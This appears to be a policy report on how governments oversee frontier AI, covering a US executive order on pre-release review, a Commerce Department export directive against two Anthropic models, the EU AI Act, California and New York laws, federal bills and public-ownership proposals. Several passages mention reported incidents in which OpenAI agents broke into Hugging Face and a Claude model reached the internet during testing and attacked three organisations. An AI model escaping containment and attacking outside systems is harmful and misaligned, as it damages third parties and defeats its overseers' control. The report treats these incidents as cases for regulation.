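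1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark. The NSA has the final say over which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered.
3. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before other selected organisations get the model.
4. The lab and the government together choose these "trusted partners", which can use the early access to fix flaws in important systems.

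The process is voluntary. The order says that it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that the government has no veto and that labs control when they release a model. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft in May, apparently because he feared it would put American labs at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

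Under the White House commitments of 2023, companies worked out for themselves which models were covered. The NSA now decides this using a secret benchmark, so outsiders can't check whether the agency treats competing labs alike, and a lab can't run the test itself to find out early whether its model will be covered.

Thirty days is also a short time to examine a frontier model. METR's team needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question about the pace of research. A review tied to release misses what happens during development, including OpenAI's July test in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski cite that incident to argue that regulators look too much at the terms on which labs release models and too little at how people deploy and contain them.

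The order sets no penalty for staying out, but both law firms expect agencies to create incentives to take part and warn that voluntary standards could later become conditions of government contracts. After what happened to Anthropic, labs also had reason to doubt they could refuse a request from the administration without consequences.

### What the order meant for CAISI

The Commerce Department's CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with several leading labs. The order added classified tests by the security agencies. WilmerHale advised labs to check how the new framework fits with their existing agreements and what it might add to them. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role in designing the benchmark.

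This shifts testing towards security agencies, which are used to keeping secrets. CAISI has published findings on models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which outside researchers can compare with their own. Security agencies know more about real attacks and can test for abilities that nobody should describe in public, but their results are much less useful for telling customers, allies or Congress how dangerous a model is.

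By December the review was still voluntary, although some bills in Congress would replace it. Labs also went beyond the order in cooperating with the government. Several reportedly let officials vet customers for their strongest models, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first about the encryption weaknesses they had found. Such cooperation depends on good relations, and Anthropic's relations with the government had already broken down again ten days after Trump signed the order.

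### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. According to Anthropic, the department told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

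The government said it was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The government did not publish the legal basis for its action. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, tries to reconstruct it. The government most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

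New export rules normally go through a public consultation, but the Commerce Department can skip it by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular product or customer. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

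Whether the law allows this depends on what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein discusses three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | How well the law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, since the weights are the technology itself | Some foreign employees, but not customers, who never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools | Foreigners seeking such answers, if Anthropic's filters work |
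| Any use of the model | Doubtfully, since the rules have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet | All foreign users |

The letter, as Anthropic described it, covered any use of the models, and the legal case for a ban that broad is the weakest. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The legal dispute would then depend on a technical question, whether the filters worked, on which the two sides disagreed and the public had little evidence.

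### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans too

The letter applied to users by nationality, so it covered a Canadian student in Boston but not an American working in Paris. Online companies can usually tell roughly where a user is, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, let alone within hours, so the only safe way to obey was to switch the models off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

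Such checks would make a future order more precise, but they would have drawbacks. Labs would have to collect identity documents from millions of people who only want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. Business customers would have to check which of their employees were foreign. Rozenshtein points out that restrictions on staff might also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and in the long run would make it harder to hire the foreign experts on whom American labs depend.

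On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing model security. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The order to restore access followed a new commitment about future testing. Under the executive order, pre-release review was not supposed to become a legal requirement. But an export ban gave the Commerce Department another way to get a lab's cooperation, since Anthropic could not sell its best models until the department was satisfied. That looks much more like licensing than the arrangement the executive order described, although it applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks.

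### What the shutdown cost

Because Anthropic ran Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as closed models, the government could stop their use worldwide with a letter to one company. It couldn't do the same to a model of similar general ability whose weights are public, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month later. AINauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* argues that export controls on software don't work, citing attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s. Those attempts failed partly because anyone could copy the programs. Users of a closed model never get a copy, so export controls clearly can work on it.

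Concentration also caused the side effects. A business that bought Claude through two cloud companies, in case one failed, lost access to the affected models on both because the order applied to the developer. Customers could still use older Claude models or switch to a competitor.

Nobody has published the total cost. As a rough illustration, Anthropic's reported growth implies that it earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If losing the two models had cut that by a tenth for 18 days, the loss would have been about $230 million. Revenue still grew in the next quarter, though more slowly, and the figures can't show whether the order contributed to the slowdown. The larger economic risk was to customers' confidence. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have made customers doubt the American AI industry as a whole.

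Woodward and Rogoyski focus on businesses and governments in allied countries, which lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They argue that for these countries, frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, "without regard to alliances". The directive applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency. AINauten lists South Korean company SK Telecom's access to Mythos among the reported triggers, so a customer's being based in an allied country may not have reassured US officials.

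Among other measures, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They admit that the danger is still mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins exploit basic security failings, which a country can fix without a frontier model. Britain and the United States also kept cooperating in practice. Three weeks after the controls ended, their testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3.

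### Was the government right to act?

The first argument for the directive is urgency. If a model already on sale gives attackers effective help, any delay gives them more time to use it, and the voluntary review had no power to recall the model. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. By his account, the government used export law as a last resort. The second argument is that a lab that earns money from a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is safe enough to stay on sale.

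Sacks said the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, is one of its main compute providers and also competes with it. Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning more believable, but it also had a reason to want a rival's product off the market. An independent assessment would have removed the doubt about its motives.

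Restricting foreigners was also an odd way to deal with the danger. American criminals can misuse a model too, and if Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from Americans, Americans would have kept full access. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, including GPT-5.5. Withdrawing Anthropic's model did little to stop attackers if those models could do the same things. If Fable 5 was much more dangerous, the 18 days gave the company time to improve its safeguards. The government published no evidence showing which was true.

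The government did not publish any criteria, so other labs could not know what would lead to the same treatment. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This made the directive look like part of that earlier quarrel, even if the Commerce Department had acted for security reasons. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the administration had just created a framework for reviewing models, but bypassed it and used the fastest and least accountable power available.

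But the framework could not have done the same job, because it covers models only before release and lets labs decline. An official who wanted to stop a released model could only ask the lab to do so or impose an export ban. A law could provide milder options than a ban, such as ordering the lab to fix a specific weakness by a deadline, or to suspend only the risky functions until an independent tester has checked them.

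Anthropic doesn't oppose such a power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay saying the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure. The Pentagon case shows why published standards matter. Lin could compare Hegseth's reasons with the conditions in the 2010 law, but no such standard existed for judging the June letter.

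## What powers have lawmakers given to regulators?

The European Union, California, New York and China have rules that set out in advance what AI companies must do and, in some cases, when officials may step in. The table compares these rules on four questions.

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | China: rules on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered?** | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies as in California | Companies offering AI services to the public |
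| **What must they disclose?** | Documentation and serious incidents to officials, a summary of training data to the public | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, to officials |
| **Who tests?** | The lab, but the Commission can run its own evaluation | The lab | The lab | The company, against an official standard |
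| **Who can stop a release?** | The Commission can request withdrawal and fine a lab that refuses | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | Officials, by withholding registration |

### What the EU asks of the largest models

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel*.

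Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can add a smaller model with comparable abilities or reach. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's guidance lists four risks to look for: help with biological attacks, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation.

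A voluntary code of practice fills in the detail of the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, send officials a report on each covered model and generally bring in outside evaluators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signatories can expect fewer requests for information. The code gives some legal weight to labs' own safety frameworks, because a signatory that ignores its framework weakens its best evidence that it obeys the Act.

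Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could only ask for cooperation. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request changes. The Commission's *Article 93* lists the possible changes, which go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

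Lawyers disagree about how strong the last power is. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the AI Office can't restrict a model from the European market. This contradicts the text of Article 93, which says the Commission "may request" a withdrawal. But Scannell has a point in practice, because the sanction for a lab that refuses is a fine. The Commission can't take a model offline itself, and a model whose weights are public would stay online anyway.

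Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a general-purpose AI model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a fine depends heavily on which year's turnover is used. Its reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion, and a fine decided in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion, roughly what the company spends on compute in two weeks. A fine decided in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, when third-quarter revenue was a twelfth of what it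 was in the same quarter of 2026.

Before fining a lab, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June. These protections take time, though. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine, long enough for a lab to release several generations of models.

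### Does the Act cover a lab's own tests?

The first serious use of these powers concerns harm done during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relays this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

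Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Hugging Face's servers were outside the laboratory, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose in such a setting. This suggests a deliberate test, so an escape fits the definition badly.

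The Commission's better argument is that a lab can place a model on the market by using it internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer does this when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses can be exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. A lab whose engineers use an unreleased frontier model to write code is therefore probably covered, though a lab still testing whether the model is safe to use has a stronger claim to the exemption.

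The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that one of the OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, but MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was already on sale, that may also help the Commission, because OpenAI can hardly rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. *Article 55* also requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", so a poorly contained test could count as a failure to assess them.

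The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers should update the Act if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models.

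Such an update would have to give labs a duty under the Act to contain a model before it escapes, because ending the exemption only after an escape would just let the Commission punish the lab afterwards. The update could create this duty by requiring secure test environments for every model expected to pass the compute threshold. Labs usually know before a large run how much compute they will use.

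### California and New York

American states have acted while Congress debates. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead relies on disclosure and took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to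 $1 million per violation.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, for example if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

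The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. From January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

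Both states considered a power to keep dangerous models off the market, then dropped it. The remaining rules are still useful because a lab can no longer abandon its published framework without saying so, and it can face a penalty for false statements about its safety work. But each lab still writes its own framework, so a cautious lab that promises more takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

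### The contest over federal law

The main dispute in Washington is over whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on developing models, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said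 the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. States could no longer respond to a new danger until the three years were up, and Congress is slow to act. Supporters want to spare developers from having to follow differing state rules. That burden is still small for frontier developers, because California and New York require nearly the same things of the same few companies, so the supporters' case depends on what other states might do next.

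Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting objections and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the frontier-model part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes how the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. They start at 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and the very largest must hire government-licensed outside auditors.

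A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. This resembles Ball's plan for licensed private overseers, and labs could still prefer lenient auditors. But unlike in Ball's plan, the largest labs couldn't opt out.

The bill would also widen the duty to report incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts loss of control as an incident whether or not it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would then probably be reportable, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a company to announce it.

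Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger power, the power to block a release the government judges unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by mid-September. Klobuchar insisted that government experts verify and test the models.

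A public standard and a right to go to court would answer the main complaints about the June directive. They would also bring the dispute over evidence into the open, because a judge can't review a finding that a model is unsafe without seeing how officials reached it. If that evidence came from a classified benchmark, the lab might have to contest results it couldn't fully examine.

After OpenAI's July incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put forward a third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down any of their models that cost $100 million or more to train.

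None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### Enforcement through the courts

States can sue AI companies without waiting for a specialised regulator. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A month earlier, eight other states had sued the company, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young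 users and wants to work with the states.

In a lawsuit, a state can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so California may learn more about OpenAI's test than the public did from the company's account. A court's ruling on foreseeable harm could also influence how other labs contain their agents. But courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, usually long after the event, and each side hires experts to argue about what a careful lab would have done. Detailed safety rules would make that question easier to answer, so lawsuits and regulation support each other here, much as the economic models of liability predict.

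### China's approvals and export controls

Of the four, only China requires companies to clear a government process before launch. The Cyberspace Administration's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people.

An official 2024 standard sets out the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from violating "core socialist values" to discrimination. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate refusal test, the model must decline at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and may decline no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

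These numbers are precise, but they measure what a chatbot says to the public and show little about whether a model can find software flaws or escape a test. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. Europe's rules may also leave out internal use. China's system gives officials firm control over domestic launches but much less control over the dangers that most concern Western safety institutes.

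That may change. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The promise has not yet become law.

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes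 effect.

The American letter of June covered any use of two models by foreigners, whereas China's draft does not restrict online use. The draft therefore protects Chinese labs' foreign sales while giving Beijing some control over where their restricted models run. The rules for open-weight models will matter most to other countries, because businesses that keep Chinese models as a backup in case America cuts off access are relying on China to keep allowing their release.

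### How thresholds pick out a few firms

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lawmakers choose which companies to regulate by compute, revenue or cost, and each measure leaves out different developers.

Compute thresholds apply to individual models. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties in Europe but none under SB 53. Even a leading lab's model can fall below the American threshold, as GPT-5 probably did.

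A revenue threshold applies to companies and spares small ones the paperwork. It works well for labs like Anthropic, whose sales pay for much of their compute, but it can miss a start-up that spends billions of investors' money before selling anything, or a lab behind the frontier that gives a capable model away. California limits the first problem by counting the revenue of affiliated companies, so a rich parent can't keep a lab under the threshold by making it a separate business.

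Whether a model meets the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in training costs would depend on how the lab calculates them. GPT-4 cost about $40 million if the lab counts only the wear on its chips, and about $800 million if it counts their purchase price, so the bill would cover the model only under the second method. The total also depends on whether the lab includes the cost of its experiments. Unless the bill specifies a method, labs can choose whichever gives the lower figure.

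SB 53 imposes its main duties only on developers that meet both of its tests, which keeps the number of regulated firms small but exempts any developer that misses one. A rule that applied to developers meeting either test would cover more companies. Lawmakers could then let officials exempt models that turned out to be harmless, roughly as the EU's rebuttable presumption does.

### Can the regulators use these powers?

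In July, 36 people worked in the unit of the European Commission's AI Office that evaluates frontier models, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

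Other governments have put their technical experts in bodies with less power. UK AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it tests models by agreement with the labs. CAISI also relies on agreements, and Congress gives it about $10 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over two hours, and the equivalent of UK AISI's annual budget in less than a day.

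Testing a model costs far less than building one, so comparing an evaluator's budget with a lab's compute bill exaggerates the evaluator's disadvantage. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to study the pace of Anthropic's research. At that rate, the Commission's 36 evaluators could carry out more than 50 such studies a year if they did nothing else. But they have much other work, and by September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, or about one company per evaluator. If the Commission concentrated on three leading labs, it could assign 12 evaluators to each.

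Hiring more evaluators is hard, because the leading labs pay even junior researchers more than almost any Commission official earns. The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, which helps, but most of the best-qualified experts have ties to the labs.

Legal power is most useful when voluntary evaluators cannot proceed, as happened to METR when Anthropic dropped part of its assessment. The Commission can fine a lab that withholds documents or access. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, in effect since 10 August, for how the Commission appoints experts and gains access to a model. According to the law firm CMS, an earlier draft of the rules allowed officials to demand source code, weights and access to the hosting hardware. With those rights, a small team could learn more than a large one that relies on a lab's voluntary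 cooperation.

Using these powers is also politically risky. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its digital competition rules. Withdrawing a model would also hurt European businesses that rely on it, and few European alternatives are comparable. The Commission is therefore more likely to demand information and safeguards than to order a recall. Article 93 offers a middle course, in which a lab proposes safeguards and the Commission makes them binding.

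The EU still depends on companies to tell it what to look for. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". The Commission asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a lab for refusing such a request if the Act covers the model.

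## Could states own, fund or build frontier AI themselves?

A government that owned a lab wouldn't have to ask for access to its models. Its officials could read the test results, question the researchers and block the release of a dangerous model. But some ways of owning, funding or building AI give governments no such access. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The table compares six options on both points, dividing oversight into information and power over release.

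| Option | Money | Information | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares without votes** | Dividends, or the proceeds of a sale | What any shareholder gets | None |
| **Shares with control** | The same | What the board sees | Votes or a veto, in that company only |
| **Full nationalisation** | All the profits and all the losses | Everything the lab knows | Complete, for the labs the state owns |
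| **Public–private partnership** | The state pays part of the cost and may share the revenue | Whatever the agreement grants | Shared with the other partners |
| **Public data centre** | Rent, after a large outlay | Who uses how much compute | None, beyond conditions in the lease |
| **National model** | Mostly a cost | Everything about that model | Complete, for that model only |

A state can have some control over a company without sharing in its profits, through a special stake called a "golden share". One such share let the US government keep a U.S. Steel plant open. A golden share in an AI lab could give a state a say over the release of new models.

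### Washington looks for a stake

On 5 June 2026, President Trump confirmed reports that officials were considering government stakes in the leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the White House had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in AI companies' profits. A month later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as still at an early stage.

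A 5% stake in OpenAI would be modest when divided among the whole population. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would give each American about $7 a year. If the shares carried no special rights, the government would learn no more about OpenAI's models than any other investor.

A public stake could also benefit OpenAI. Tech Policy Press suggests that such stakes may be useful to the largest AI companies because they face a crisis of legitimacy. The R Street Institute warns that even a minority stake becomes a means of control when officials have political influence over the company. Both effects are plausible. A government shareholder that also awards defence contracts and issues export licences can get its way without using its votes, and the company could expect favours in return.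 Outsiders would find either kind of influence hard to detect.

Washington's existing stakes are mostly in industries that supply or surround AI. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies, in fields such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel and became the chipmaker's largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid. Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control without an exit strategy.

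The legal basis for the Intel deal is uncertain. The LPE Project points out that Congress never explicitly authorised it, and that Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could declare it void. The leading labs aren't waiting for grants like Intel's, so the government would need a gift, a purchase or a new law to take a stake in one. According to the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, the federal government has never taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

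### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders quickly supported the Intel stake, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. He has since proposed a US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would give the public half of every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics.

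Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. If it sold ten shares to investors, the original owners' stake would fall from 50% to 45.5%, compared with 47.6% if the Treasury got no more shares. The Treasury's stake would stay at half, so private owners would bear all the dilution. This would make raising money more costly for labs that sell shares to pay for compute.

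A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members, no more than four of them from one party, from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The public's directors would have to promote safety, workers' welfare, competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders' profits.

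The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. Executives usually decide on releases without a shareholder vote, so the commission's influence over a new model's release would depend mainly on its directors.

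One clause bars the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This protects competition, but it would probably also prevent the commission from getting several labs to delay dangerous models together. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it didn't want to pause alone, and a common owner could have solved that problem.

Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, but David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026).

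### The state as owner and regulator

The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's market value each year. Sanders's office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, which would allow about $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per American if households got all of it. But the bill bars payments that would require selling shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, and labs that spend most of their revenue on compute have little to pay out. Fortune (2026) called a public stake in companies with such heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer", though the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

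Because the payments depend on market value, the government would gain from high share prices. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If a regulator held back one of its models and the shares fell by 10%, a government that owned half the company would lose about $88 billion, and one that owned 5% would lose about $9 billion. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest even for a 5% stake.

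The American Action Forum adds that a government with shares in the leading companies has a reason to protect them from new competitors. Sanders's bill addresses some of these conflicts by separating the commission from the regulators and publishing its votes every quarter. But Congress would still spend the fund's money while writing safety rules and setting the regulators' budgets. Non-voting shares don't remove the conflict either, because they also lose value when a regulator blocks a release.

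### The case for nationalisation

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, proposed in May that states nationalise parts of the AI industry. DBS's podcast episode *Kopi Time E178*, in which they respond to critics, also considers public ownership of a substantial stake in the companies.

In *Who should own AI*, Khanna (2026) sets out Baig and Annett's case before disagreeing with it. They argue that advanced AI could help people attack power grids or design a lethal pathogen. States already control nuclear technology because it can supply energy or destroy cities, and Baig and Annett think states may need to control AI in a similar way. They also worry that the few companies building these systems could turn economic power into political power. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the profits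 because it paid for decades of research and produced much of the training data.

Not all the arguments for nationalisation require it. A tax or non-voting shares could give the public its share of the profits. Safety requires someone outside the lab to have power over whether a model is released, which a law can provide without changing who owns the company. The worry about political power is the best argument for nationalisation, because the private owners of a regulated lab can still use its wealth to influence its regulators.

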